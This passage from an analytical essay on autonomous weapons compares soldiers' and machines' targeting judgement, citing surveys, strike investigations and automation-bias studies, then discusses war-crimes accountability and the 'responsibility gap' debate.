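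Other studies measure how closely models agree with people. The Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed, collected nearly 40 million decisions about whom the car should spare. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) found strong preferences for saving more people and for saving the young. Kazuhiro Takemoto (2024) put similar dilemmas to several language models and found that their preferences were broadly similar to people's, though often more extreme.

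Players of the Moral Machine also tended to spare people of higher social status. A model that shared this preference would agree with the players more closely, but the preference would make its moral judgments worse. A model's agreement with people is not independent confirmation that those people are right, because the model learned from what people wrote.

The proportionality experiment shows another way in which agreement can mislead. The American public's median answer for the headquarters was 47.5 deaths, close to the officers' median of 50. But the public's answers, unlike the officers', showed no statistically significant tendency to allow more deaths for the more important target. A program that answered "50" to every question would match the officers' median for both targets without weighing deaths against the target's importance.

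Agreement is better evidence when the people who agree know the subject, have the facts and reached their views separately. A model whose answers differ from those of nearly all such people is probably wrong, and staff should find out why. In the experiment, though, people who knew the subject gave limits that differed by a factor of ten, so almost any limit a model gave could match the view of a respectable group of experts.

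## How well soldiers judge, alone and with a machine's advice

The academics and officers in the proportionality experiment worked from a written description and could take their time, whereas a soldier at a checkpoint may have ten seconds to decide and may not have slept. Whether a machine should take over his decisions depends partly on how well he makes them in those conditions.

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argues that critics seldom ask how well soldiers judge, and instead compare the machine with an ideal soldier who sees clearly, reasons well, controls his anger and does what he has decided to do. Heller says no such person exists, least of all in combat.

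### The recruit and the toy guns

Human Rights Watch gave the example of two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. It argued that a person would recognise the game and the mother's fear, but a machine might detect two armed people and a third running towards it.

Heller thinks a machine could get most versions of this scene right by recognising a toy or translating what the mother shouts. But if the guns look real and her words don't help, he accepts that a human soldier would be better at understanding what is happening.

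He then makes the soldier a new recruit who has been awake for 36 hours and recently saw a close friend die. Noisy fighting surrounds him, and the children are now 15. This soldier has the ability that Human Rights Watch describes, but he may not use it. He may well mistake the mother's fear for anger, or pull the trigger before he has thought about it.

Heller also thinks soldiers need to judge intentions less often than critics suppose. Sparrow treats recognising surrender as recognising an intention, but Heller answers that surrender legally depends on what a soldier does. Nobody may shoot a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands, even if they suspect a trick, but a soldier who gives no sign of surrender remains a lawful target however much he wants to stop fighting. Heller also points out that fighters have been fooling human enemies with false surrenders for centuries,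 so people can't be very good at detecting them.

That answer works well for false surrenders but less well for sincere ones, because a frightened man may not use any of the standard signals.

Most of Heller's evidence about soldiers comes from psychology. In one experiment, students holding a gun were more likely than students holding a ball to think a man in a picture had a gun too. American military cadets mistook tools for guns more often just after seeing the face of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing. Operators of the Patriot air defence system, who had to decide whether aircraft were hostile, made more mistakes when misleading information came early than when it came late. Police officers whom researchers had made anxious gave wrong answers almost 20% of the time, nearly double their usual rate, and sometimes shot suspects who were surrendering. In Norway, 59% of severely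 sleep-deprived cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants.

Heller misdescribes a well-known study by Joshua Correll and colleagues (2002). He says it found that police officers mistakenly shot black suspects more often than white ones, but its participants were students and members of the public. Correll's team tested police officers five years later. Both the officers and the public took longer to respond correctly when a picture contradicted the racial stereotype, but only the public needed less evidence to shoot a black man than a white one.

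The correction matters because Heller believes training can do very little about bias. He cites a US Army review according to which soldiers in combat are unlikely to have time for techniques for reducing bias, such as considering the opposite of what they are about to do. Correll's officers may have benefited instead from practice at deciding whether to shoot.

These experiments show that soldiers make many mistakes, but none gave a machine the same task, so a machine could make more. Heller's evidence that machines recognise things well includes a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy, and a security firm's product that recognised certain types of weapon with nearly 95% certainty. Neither result is strong evidence that a machine could recognise a man half hidden by smoke. Heller accuses critics of comparing machines with an ideal human,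 but he compares tired, frightened soldiers with machines that he expects somebody to build.

### What soldiers report about themselves

In 2006 the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. The survey was anonymous and was the first in the series to ask about battlefield ethics.

One in ten of the soldiers and Marines surveyed said they had mistreated civilians, defined as stealing from a civilian, or unnecessarily damaging property or hitting or kicking someone (Sara Wood, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, American Forces Press Service, 2007). Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture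 to save a comrade's life. *Compromised Conscience*, a review of research on moral injury among emergency workers, notes that more than 28% of soldiers and 31% of Marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know what to do.

The army's acting surgeon general, Gale Pollock, told reporters that the troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them. This is hard to reconcile with the one in ten who had just reported mistreating someone or damaging property.

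The figures may not be typical of the whole force, because officials told the Associated Press that they had chosen the units with the most combat. The published results also differ. The Associated Press put the share of soldiers who would report a comrade for killing or wounding an innocent civilian at a little more than half, but a later article in The Lancet gives 44% for the same survey.

That article, *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011), describes how an American general in Iraq ordered ethics training for everyone under his command when the 2007 survey showed no improvement. Officers taught their immediate subordinates, who then taught theirs, until the training had reached every soldier. In sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, small groups watched short clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*,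 then discussed what they would do and what their leaders expected of them.

Warner and colleagues studied one brigade of about 3,500 soldiers. They compared 397 who answered the 2007 survey before the training with 421 who answered the same questions three to four months after the training.

| What soldiers reported | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Insulted or cursed civilians to their faces | 29.7% | 20.7% |
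| Damaged or destroyed property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a civilian unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Met ethical situations they did not know how to handle | 30.0% | 11.2% |
| Would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian | 41.6% | 64.4% |
| Would allow torture to save a soldier's life | 38.8% | 27.3% |

Chance could explain the fall in hitting and kicking, but probably not the other changes. These are large improvements for so little training. They suggest that Heller's pessimism about training does not apply to how soldiers treat civilians, even if it is justified for split-second perception.

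The study has no untrained brigade for comparison, so something else that changed during those months may explain the improvement. Warner and colleagues reply that elsewhere in Iraq, soldiers who had been deployed for longer reported worse conduct, which makes it less likely that the brigade would have improved without the training. A more serious problem is that the soldiers had recently learned from their commanders which answers were right. The survey was anonymous, which should have helped, but nobody checked the answers against complaints from Iraqi civilians or any other record of what the soldiers had done.

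Soldiers who had seen more combat were more likely to admit mistreating people. After accounting for combat exposure, Warner and colleagues found no link between post-traumatic stress disorder and admitting mistreatment. But only 28 soldiers in the second survey admitted mistreatment, and only eight of those had screened positive for the disorder, so the study could easily have missed a link.

These surveys asked about deliberate misconduct, not mistakes. A soldier who shot a farmer he mistook for a bomber could have answered "never" to every question about his own conduct. The answers about reporting comrades are more useful for a comparison with machines. Even after the training, more than a third of soldiers did not say they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. An army that relies on such reports will undercount its soldiers' wrongful killings, so its soldiers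 will look more reliable than they are.

### Three strikes and a firefight

Official investigations give a closer view of mistakes. American inquiries into three strikes in Afghanistan found failures at different steps.

On 21 February 2010, American helicopters fired on three vehicles in Uruzgan province and killed as many as 23 civilians. A drone crew in Nevada had been watching the vehicles for hours and describing them to the commander of American troops about 12 km away. Analysts in Florida watching the same video had reported children. Major General Timothy McHale's investigation found that the drone crew had ignored or played down signs that the people were not hostile. The commander came to believe that the vehicles carried only men of fighting age. McHale also criticised command posts that had enough information to question this but did not.

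Somebody had therefore seen the children. The failure was in the reporting, because the person who had to decide received an uncertain observation as if it were certain. Better image recognition might have given the crew another report of children to play down.

The 2015 attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, which killed 42 people, began when the aircrew failed to find the right building. According to the US military's inquiry, the crew had the correct coordinates for a compound that the Taliban had seized. But the aircraft had moved several miles away because the crew thought someone had fired a missile at it, and from there its sensors pointed to an open field. The crew looked for a nearby building that matched a spoken description of the compound and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft came closer and its sensors pointed to the right place, the crew kept the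 hospital as their target.

Heller uses this case to illustrate two biases. The hospital had an arch like one on the Taliban building, and the Americans took this as confirmation without considering how common arches are in the region.

A second step failed. The crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing. The hospital was on headquarters' list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed the match. A simple program with no power to fire could have detected it.

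An American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military expected a suicide attack using a white Toyota Corolla, and drone crews followed a white Corolla for about eight hours while its driver, an aid worker, did his job. People watching saw him load containers of water into the car and misinterpreted them as explosives. Lieutenant General Sami Said, who investigated for the air force, blamed mistakes in carrying out the operation, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. He found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the strike, but said it would have been easy to miss at the time.

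The crews in Kabul had a whole working day to decide, whereas most of Heller's experiments test split-second decisions. In the extra hours they saw more innocent acts that they could misread. Said recommended having someone present whose job was to challenge the team's assumptions. This change in procedure would not require anyone to become less biased.

These inquiries cannot show how often soldiers get such decisions wrong. The strikes received unusual attention because many people died, and in two cases because journalists or a well-known charity pressed for answers. There is usually no public record when a drone crew suspects a car, notices a child and flies away, or when a wrongful killing is never investigated.

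In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026) describes a smaller mistake of his own. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khost, in eastern Afghanistan. They had been fighting for twenty hours and climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was tracking them and getting closer. His snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they fired on the wrong location. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

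The reports had all agreed, but they may not have been independent. Men who have heard that the enemy is approaching are more likely to interpret movement as the enemy, so three reports can provide little more evidence than one.

Ramos thinks software might have helped by comparing the reports and pointing out contradictions, but he opposes letting it decide in close ground combat. A child crouching at the roadside could be playing, hurt or planting a bomb. He believes soldiers can weigh intent and social cues, while a machine only calculates probabilities. He would allow autonomous weapons more scope in the air or on the open sea, where the surroundings are less confusing.

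His story does not support this conclusion very well, because he had human judgement, experienced men and good equipment, and they were not enough. It does support having something check a soldier's decision, but it does not show whether that check should come from a machine, another person or both.

### Soldiers who did not shoot

Defenders of human judgement have better evidence in cases where soldiers could lawfully have killed and chose not to. Walzer collected several in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier running along a trench half-dressed, holding up his trousers. Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man holding up his trousers no longer looked to him like a fascist. In the First World War, the Italian officer Emilio Lussu had an Austrian officer in his sights but could not bring himself to fire when the man lit a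 cigarette. He offered the rifle to his corporal, who also refused.

In another of Walzer's cases, the English poet Robert Graves saw a German soldier taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man. He handed his rifle to the sergeant beside him, who shot the German.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, tells a more recent story in *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 his sniper team was hiding on a mountain near Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of about five or six approached with some goats. She walked slowly round them, and they realised she had a radio and was scouting for the Taliban. Fighters arrived soon afterwards. Scharre writes that nobody on the team had suggested shooting her. He thinks the law would have allowed it, and that a robot built to attack every lawful target would have killed her.

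On Melzer's reading of the law, a child who passes on military information for an attack can lose her protection, which supports Scharre's first point. But the designers of the robot Scharre imagines could forbid it to fire at anyone the size of a small child, and it would then never shoot the girl. They could not easily list in advance every case in which soldiers would feel the same reluctance, because few people would think to include one like that of a man holding up his trousers.

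Soldiers' restraint can also affect politics. In February 1986, Philippine marines with armoured vehicles stopped in front of crowds protecting rebel soldiers in Manila and did not fire. President Ferdinand Marcos fled the country a few days later. He might have stayed in power if he had had machines that would obey any order.

Soldiers do not reliably refuse to fire on civilians, though. In Petrograd in 1917, men of the Volynsky Regiment fired on a crowd and killed dozens of people, then mutinied the next morning rather than do it again. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. The army replaced him, and soldiers killed hundreds of people at least.

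These stories show that soldiers are capable of restraint, but not how often they exercise it, because nobody recorded the times a soldier might have held back but fired. Orwell and Graves were also writers, and people remember sparing an enemy partly because it was unusual.

The best-known estimate of how often soldiers fire in battle is unreliable. The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed after the Second World War that no more than about a quarter of infantrymen in battle fired their weapons. Many writers took this as a sign of a deep reluctance to kill. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller found no evidence that Marshall had collected the data for such a figure. Even an accurate figure would not show how many soldiers held their fire out of mercy, since a soldier may also do so because he is terrified or can't see anyone.

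### When a machine advises

An army could try to combine soldiers and machines if they make different mistakes. Scharre calls this "centaur" warfighting, after the half-human, half-horse creature.

The benefit of a program's advice depends on whether the program and the soldier make different mistakes. Suppose each misjudges one person in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same person only once in a hundred, and their other errors will produce disagreements that someone can check. If the same things mislead both of them, such as a phone that has changed hands, they could be wrong together up to ten times in a hundred. Their agreement would then make the officer more certain without making the person carrying the phone any safer.

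The soldier also has to know when to disagree with the program. Two accidents show why this is hard. In July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers had recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain already suspected it was hostile. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's computer wrongly classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing the two airmen.

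A general instruction to trust machines more, or less, would not have prevented both disasters, because more trust in the computer might have saved the airliner, while less might have saved the Tornado. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and two studies published in 2024 tried to measure it.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to imagine that they were operating an armed drone. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction left by a drone strike. Participants then saw a series of aerial images, each for less than a second and each with a symbol marking the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to say whether the symbol had marked enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, and then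 chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot's opinion was random. The researchers had warned participants that the robot could be wrong, yet participants changed their minds most of the time when it disagreed with them. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final ones only about half the time.

If people get 70 out of 100 answers right at first, a robot that disagrees at random with half of the 100 will challenge 35 right answers and 15 wrong ones. If people change their answer two times out of three when challenged, they abandon about 23 right answers and correct 10 wrong ones, so the number of right answers falls from 70 to about 57.

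The participants were not soldiers, the task was very hard, and they could not look at the image again or ask the robot for its reasons. It is still worrying that they relied so heavily on a robot without evidence that it was reliable. Relying on advice makes sense when one is unsure, and a good robot would have improved their answers.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, some with advice from a person and some from AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a lot. People also relied more on an adviser, human or AI, that the researchers described as highly competent.

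A short army course might turn cautious beginners into overconfident users. How an army describes a program to its officers could also affect how well they check it. Telling them the program is "90% accurate" may do harm if they don't know what the figure means. But the participants were members of the public, and trained officers with real experience of a system might behave differently.

A person can also use correct advice badly. Heller repeats an example from the American research organisation RAND, in which a commander is hunting three enemy officials. His decision-support system indicates that they are probably in a white Jeep with a black roof. He finds one on the road to the border and has it destroyed, but it is carrying civilians. Most cars in the area matched that description. Heller presents this as human bias, since the commander never asked how common such Jeeps were. But the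 system could have shown how many other vehicles matched, and leaving that out makes the mistake more likely.

Some writers expect that leaving more of the killing to machines will spare soldiers from moral injury, the lasting distress that can follow doing or witnessing something that violates one's values. Jonathan Alexander disagrees in *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025). He points out that a Marine feels responsible for where a bullet lands although he cannot steer it after firing, and that a commander feels responsible for what his troops do out of his sight. An operator may feel the same about an autonomous weapon. If so, the operator has a strong reason to check it, but might also be more distressed when it kills the wrong person. Alexander's article is theoretical, so it can't show whether operators who feel responsible catch more errors.

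How well a person can check a machine's proposals depends a lot on how many there are. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each of Lavender's names could hardly have found many mistakes, however conscientious he was.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 raised the same concern on a larger scale. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, said in March that AI tools were helping staff to sift large amounts of data in seconds and that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. He didn't say how many targets the software had proposed, how long people spent on each one, or how many they rejected.

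On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. Iranian authorities said more than 150 people died, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry blamed the United States and traced the error to outdated information about the building, which had once been part of a neighbouring military base. The report did not establish that AI had proposed the target. If outdated information was the cause, a person using the same file could have made the same mistake, and a recent photograph would have helped a careful reviewer more than a second opinion.

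### What a fair comparison needs

No study described so far can settle whether soldiers or machines choose targets better. To do that, a study would have to test both on the same cases. Instead, people tend to compare a machine's results on clear photographs with soldiers' worst recorded decisions, or a soldier's best act of restraint with the crudest robot they can imagine.

The test should include a realistic proportion of ordinary cases in which nobody should fire. If every case involves a truck bomber, a turret that shoots at every truck will get a perfect score. Some of the soldiers should be tired and under stress, as Heller would insist, and some of the cameras should be dirty.

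The soldier and the program should also have the same information in at least one version of the test. If the program receives an intercepted phone call and the soldier does not, the program may do better even if its judgement is no better. A second version could give each the equipment they would really have, since an army choosing between them needs to know how they would perform in practice. Another group of soldiers should see the program's advice, because armies are more likely to use a soldier and a program together than either alone. Some of that advice should be wrong, to test whether the soldiers notice.

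Researchers then need an agreed answer to mark against. They can have one when the question is factual, such as whether the man had put down his rifle or whether the truck contained a bomb. The experts disagreed so widely about proportionality that researchers could mark a machine only on how well it predicted the number of deaths. The markers should not know whether a soldier or a machine gave each answer.

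Any comparison of soldiers with machines must include the number of people wrongly attacked as well as the error rate. If each attack is aimed at one person, soldiers who make 50 attacks and are wrong 10% of the time will wrongly attack five people. If a machine is wrong only 5% of the time but makes attacks so easy that the army carries out 2,000, the army will wrongly attack 100 people.

Machines may also make many mistakes at once. Suppose soldiers at each of 100 checkpoints meet one farmer carrying a long-handled tool. If each group independently has a 5% chance of shooting him dead, about five farmers will die. If the same program runs every checkpoint and has a 5% chance of mistaking this kind of tool for a rifle, the average is still five deaths, but either all 100 farmers die or none do.

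An army that noticed the first death could switch off the other 99 machines and correct the fault in all of them, which it could not do with soldiers' habits. But it would have to find out that the dead man was a farmer before the others reached their checkpoints.

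## Who answers for a wrongful killing

Suppose one of those checkpoint programs mistakes a farmer's tool for a rifle and kills him. His family may want somebody to go to prison, or they may want compensation, an apology or an honest account of what happened. Different people owe the family these things, and there may be nobody they can ask for some of them.

### Kinds of accountability

People deserve moral blame when they do wrong without a good enough excuse, even if no court hears about it. Criminal liability requires a prosecutor to prove every element of an offence, usually beyond reasonable doubt. Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by people under their control. State responsibility means a country must answer for its forces' breaches of international law, often by paying compensation.

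The theologian Esther Reed, in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, describes accountability as "the obligation to explain one's action to a forum", such as a court or an inquiry. (LAWS are lethal autonomous weapon systems.) Someone can owe this explanation without having done anything wrong.

| | Soldier | Commander | Developer | State | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
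| Moral blame | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Criminal liability | Yes | Yes | Yes, but hard to prove | No | No |
| Command responsibility | Only for people he commands | Yes | Rarely, since few developers command anyone | No | No |
| State responsibility | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Duty to explain | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a law or contract requires it | Yes | No, though its records may help others to explain |

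The least controversial question is whether the machine itself is responsible. Miller (2025) thinks an autonomous weapon can be responsible for a death only in the causal sense, as a volcano can. A court could not punish a weapon even if it had criminal intent. A few legal scholars believe it could have such intent, but Heller reports that nearly everyone else on both sides of the debate rejects this.

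### What it takes to convict a soldier

A soldier who kills a civilian has not necessarily committed a war crime. According to Heller, the prosecution must show that he meant to kill a protected person, knew he was virtually certain to do so, or was reckless, meaning he knew it could happen and went ahead. Recklessness is sometimes enough under customary law, but the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), generally requires intent and knowledge.

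An honest mistake about the facts therefore rules out a conviction for a war crime. In one of Heller's examples, a soldier kills a small child because he believes her stuffed animal is a grenade. In another, a soldier destroys a Red Cross ambulance he mistakes for a tank. Neither is guilty of a war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent.

A soldier's mistaken belief must be genuine and must concern the facts. A court can disbelieve a soldier who claims to have seen a grenade in broad daylight at two metres. A soldier who knowingly shoots a prisoner has no defence if he thought the law allowed it. National law can also punish carelessness that international law does not, as American military law does with its offences of negligent homicide and dereliction of duty.

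Soldiers often say that they were following orders. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, this is a defence to a war crime only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to shoot prisoners is manifestly unlawful, so the defence does not apply to a soldier who obeys it.

On 29 October 1956, Israeli border police in the village of Kafr Qasim shot nearly 50 Arab citizens coming home from work. The police had orders to shoot anyone outside after a curfew that the victims had not heard about. Other units enforcing the same curfew let people go home. An Israeli court convicted several of the policemen in what became the best-known judgment on unlawful orders, holding that a manifestly unlawful order has a "black flag" flying above it.

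Duress raises a harder problem, because the soldier may know that the order is criminal. Dražen Erdemović, a young soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, took part in the massacre of men and boys from Srebrenica at Branjevo farm in July 1995. He said that he refused at first, and that his commander told him to hand over his rifle and line up with the victims. He estimated that he killed about 70 people.

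In October 1997, appeals judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled three to two in the case of Dražen Erdemović that duress can't be a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people, though it can reduce his sentence. Two of the majority reasoned partly that the law should set a firm limit for soldiers and protect the helpless. Antonio Cassese dissented, arguing that the law should not demand heroism, especially when the victims would have died whatever Erdemović did. Erdemović, who had earlier received ten years in prison, pleaded guilty again, this time to a war crime, and received five.

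The states that adopted the Rome Statute in July 1998 took a different approach. Article 31 allows duress as a defence even to killing, under strict conditions. The threat must be of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to the accused or another person. The accused must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, and must not intend to cause a greater harm than the one he seeks to avoid.

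The ICC has applied these conditions strictly. Dominic Ongwen, whom the Lord's Resistance Army abducted as a boy, rose to command one of its brigades. In 2021 the judges rejected his plea of duress because they found that no threat of imminent death or serious harm had made him commit his crimes as an adult commander. They took his abduction into account when sentencing him to 25 years in prison.

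### Prosecutions in practice

Soldiers are harder to hold to account than the law on paper suggests. Reporters for *In the Dark*, the New Yorker's investigative podcast, spent four years suing the American military for records of possible war crimes in Iraq and Afghanistan. Pulitzer Center's *The War Crimes That the Military Buried* (2024) describes the database they built, which covers 781 cases and more than 1,800 alleged victims.

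Military investigators dismissed at least 65% of the cases because they didn't believe a crime had occurred. These included shootings of civilians who drove towards checkpoints too fast or while distracted. Investigators considered these shootings an acceptable escalation of force. The case of the farmer with failing brakes would probably have been among them.

In 151 cases, or 19%, investigators found probable cause to believe that someone had committed a crime, broken the rules of engagement or used force without justification. The reporters linked 572 alleged perpetrators to these cases, of whom 130, about 23%, were convicted. Fewer than one in five received any confinement, and the median sentence was eight months. Commanders almost never seemed to face consequences for their subordinates' actions.

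The reporters started with Haditha, where Marines killed 24 Iraqi civilians in 2005. Prosecutors charged four Marines with murder, but three of the cases collapsed. The squad's leader, Frank Wuterich, pleaded guilty to one count of negligent dereliction of duty. His sentence, which his lawyer called "essentially a parking ticket", was a reduction in rank.

These figures do not give the conviction rate for wrongful killings. The cases include the abuse of prisoners, and some of the 572 people may have been innocent. The reporters could find only cases that the military had investigated. The military destroys many files on acquittals and dismissals but keeps records of convictions for longer, so the missing cases probably include few convictions. The Lever's *Is the Pentagon Hiding War Crimes* adds that Government Accountability Office auditors found that Central Command, which oversees American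 operations in the Middle East, appeared to routinely lose or misplace such records.

The reporters also left out drone strikes because the military does not usually treat them as crimes. The database is therefore least informative about the killings that most resemble those by an autonomous weapon.

The two strikes described earlier, on the hospital in Kunduz and the aid worker's car in Kabul, give some idea of what happens instead. After Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. It accepted that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict but brought no criminal charges, saying that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. After Kabul, it punished no one; the air force's investigation had found mistakes but no violation of law.

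These outcomes follow fairly directly from the rule on honest mistakes. The New York Times reporter Azmat Khan found "scant accountability" in the American air wars more widely, in work reproduced on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. In July 2016, for example, American forces bombed houses in northern Syria that they mistook for three Islamic State staging areas, and reported killing 85 fighters.

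Australia has gone further than most countries in pursuing its own soldiers, but it has moved slowly. In 2020 a military inquiry found evidence that special forces had unlawfully killed 39 Afghan prisoners, farmers and other non-combatants. It recommended that police investigate 19 current or former soldiers, according to TRIAL International's *Ben Roberts-Smith*. The government then set up the Office of the Special Investigator, which has opened 53 investigations with the federal police. The office's *Former Australian soldier arrested over alleged war crimes* reports that 39 of these investigations are no longer active, for lack of evidence, and ten are continuing.

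Two former soldiers face charges. Prosecutors accuse one of them, Oliver Schulz, of shooting an Afghan man, Dad Mohammad, three times in the head in a wheat field in May 2012. KIOS's *Australia charges ex‑soldier with 5 war‑crime murders in Afghanistan* (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty. His trial is due to begin in February 2027, almost 15 years after the shooting.

Police arrested Ben Roberts-Smith, Australia's most decorated living veteran, on 7 April 2026 over the deaths of five Afghans in 2009 and 2012. CDPP's *Attorney-General (Cth) v Benjamin Roberts-Smith* (2026), the federal prosecutor's page on the case, lists five offences of war crime murder. Associated Press' *Decorated Australian veteran remains behind bars on Afghan war crime charges* (2026) divides them into two charges of murder and three of aiding or abetting murder. The descriptions are compatible because Australian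 law treats a person who aids an offence as having committed it.

Roberts-Smith denies the charges. "I didn't bloody murder anyone," he told a radio interviewer in extracts broadcast on 22 October (The New Daily, *'Never committed a war crime'*, 2026). In 2023 a judge rejected his defamation claim against newspapers and found that he had probably killed four non-combatants unlawfully. The judge decided that civil case on the balance of probabilities, but the criminal court will need stronger proof.

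Men who had served with him gave much of the evidence in the civil case, and some broke down after testifying. Cases against soldiers often depend on witnesses like these, but many soldiers will not report a comrade.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap", now the usual name for cases in which a machine does harm and nobody can fairly answer for it. He argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing how it will behave. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for defects and the operator for misuse. But a machine that goes on learning after it leaves the factory may behave in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a responsibility gap.

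His argument does not apply equally to every weapon that uses machine learning. Engineers can train a weapon and then stop it from learning before it goes into battle. Its behaviour may still surprise them, but they can at least test the same program that the army will use.

Robert Sparrow, whose work on surrender came later, applied the idea to war in a 2007 article called *Killer Robots*. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal. Sparrow considered three candidates for blame and rejected them all:

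- The programmers may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets. If its choices are really its own, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their adult children do.
- The commander who sent the aircraft accepted a risk, but the more independently it chooses its targets, the less fair it is to blame him for a particular choice.
- The aircraft itself made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

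Sparrow compared such machines to child soldiers, who may act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but understand too little to bear full responsibility. He argued that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, partly because we owe this to the people we kill, including enemies. He concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

### Replies to the gap

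Schieman replies in *The Soldier's Share* that no soldier is independent in the way Sparrow's argument requires. Soldiers kill on behalf of a political community, and their commanders decide where to send them and with what weapons, so blame in war is always shared.

Schieman tests this on Steven Green, an American private who, with other soldiers, raped and murdered a 14-year-old Iraqi girl in 2006 and killed her parents and younger sister. The army had waived its rules to enlist him despite his criminal record. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman thinks Green bears full blame, but that his superiors were also to blame for leaving him on duty when they had overwhelming evidence that he could not be trusted to kill only lawful targets.

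Schieman thinks a commander has a similar duty towards a weapon. The American Captor mine, which entered service in the late 1970s, lay under water and launched a torpedo when it detected the sound of a Soviet submarine. It could not detect whether there was a war on, so the navy had to decide that and put the mines where they were unlikely to hit civilian ships. A commander who releases a weapon in a place too complicated for it is to blame for the result, even if he never intended it. Schieman answers "so much the worse for fairness" to the complaint that this is unfair to commanders.

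This is persuasive when there were warnings. Green's superiors had several, and an officer who has read that a turret fails to recognise raised hands has also been warned. It is less persuasive when careful testing found no fault, because the commander then resembles a captain whose best-behaved sailor suddenly murders someone. The navy might still relieve the captain of command, but few people would blame him for the murder.

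Schieman also relies on the legal doctrine of command responsibility, but Heller's analysis counts against him. Under the Rome Statute, a commander can be liable if he should have known about his subordinates' crimes, but only if they actually committed crimes. A weapon is not a subordinate and does not commit crimes. If no human involved had the necessary intent or knowledge, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Schieman's argument therefore justifies moral blame in some cases where a court could not convict.

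Miller argues that commanders, designers, manufacturers and operators share responsibility if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and used or supplied it anyway. He accepts that a legal or regulatory gap may remain. Sharing responsibility makes it easy for each person to blame the others, which critics call the problem of many hands.

Heller thinks a prosecutor can benefit when many people are involved in an attack, because only one of them needs to have known of the danger. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know this could happen, but the programmer who tested it did, so Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. That may be harder than he suggests, because aiding normally requires someone else to have committed a crime, and the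 officer has not. At the ICC, the prosecutor would also have to show that the programmer acted for the purpose of assisting the crime, and a programmer who only kept quiet about a fault probably did not.

Reed proposes "imputed accountability". To impute an act to someone is to treat it as theirs, whether or not they performed it. She thinks this is necessary because the other ways of holding people to account are failing. For example, Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful, but most have no system for doing so.

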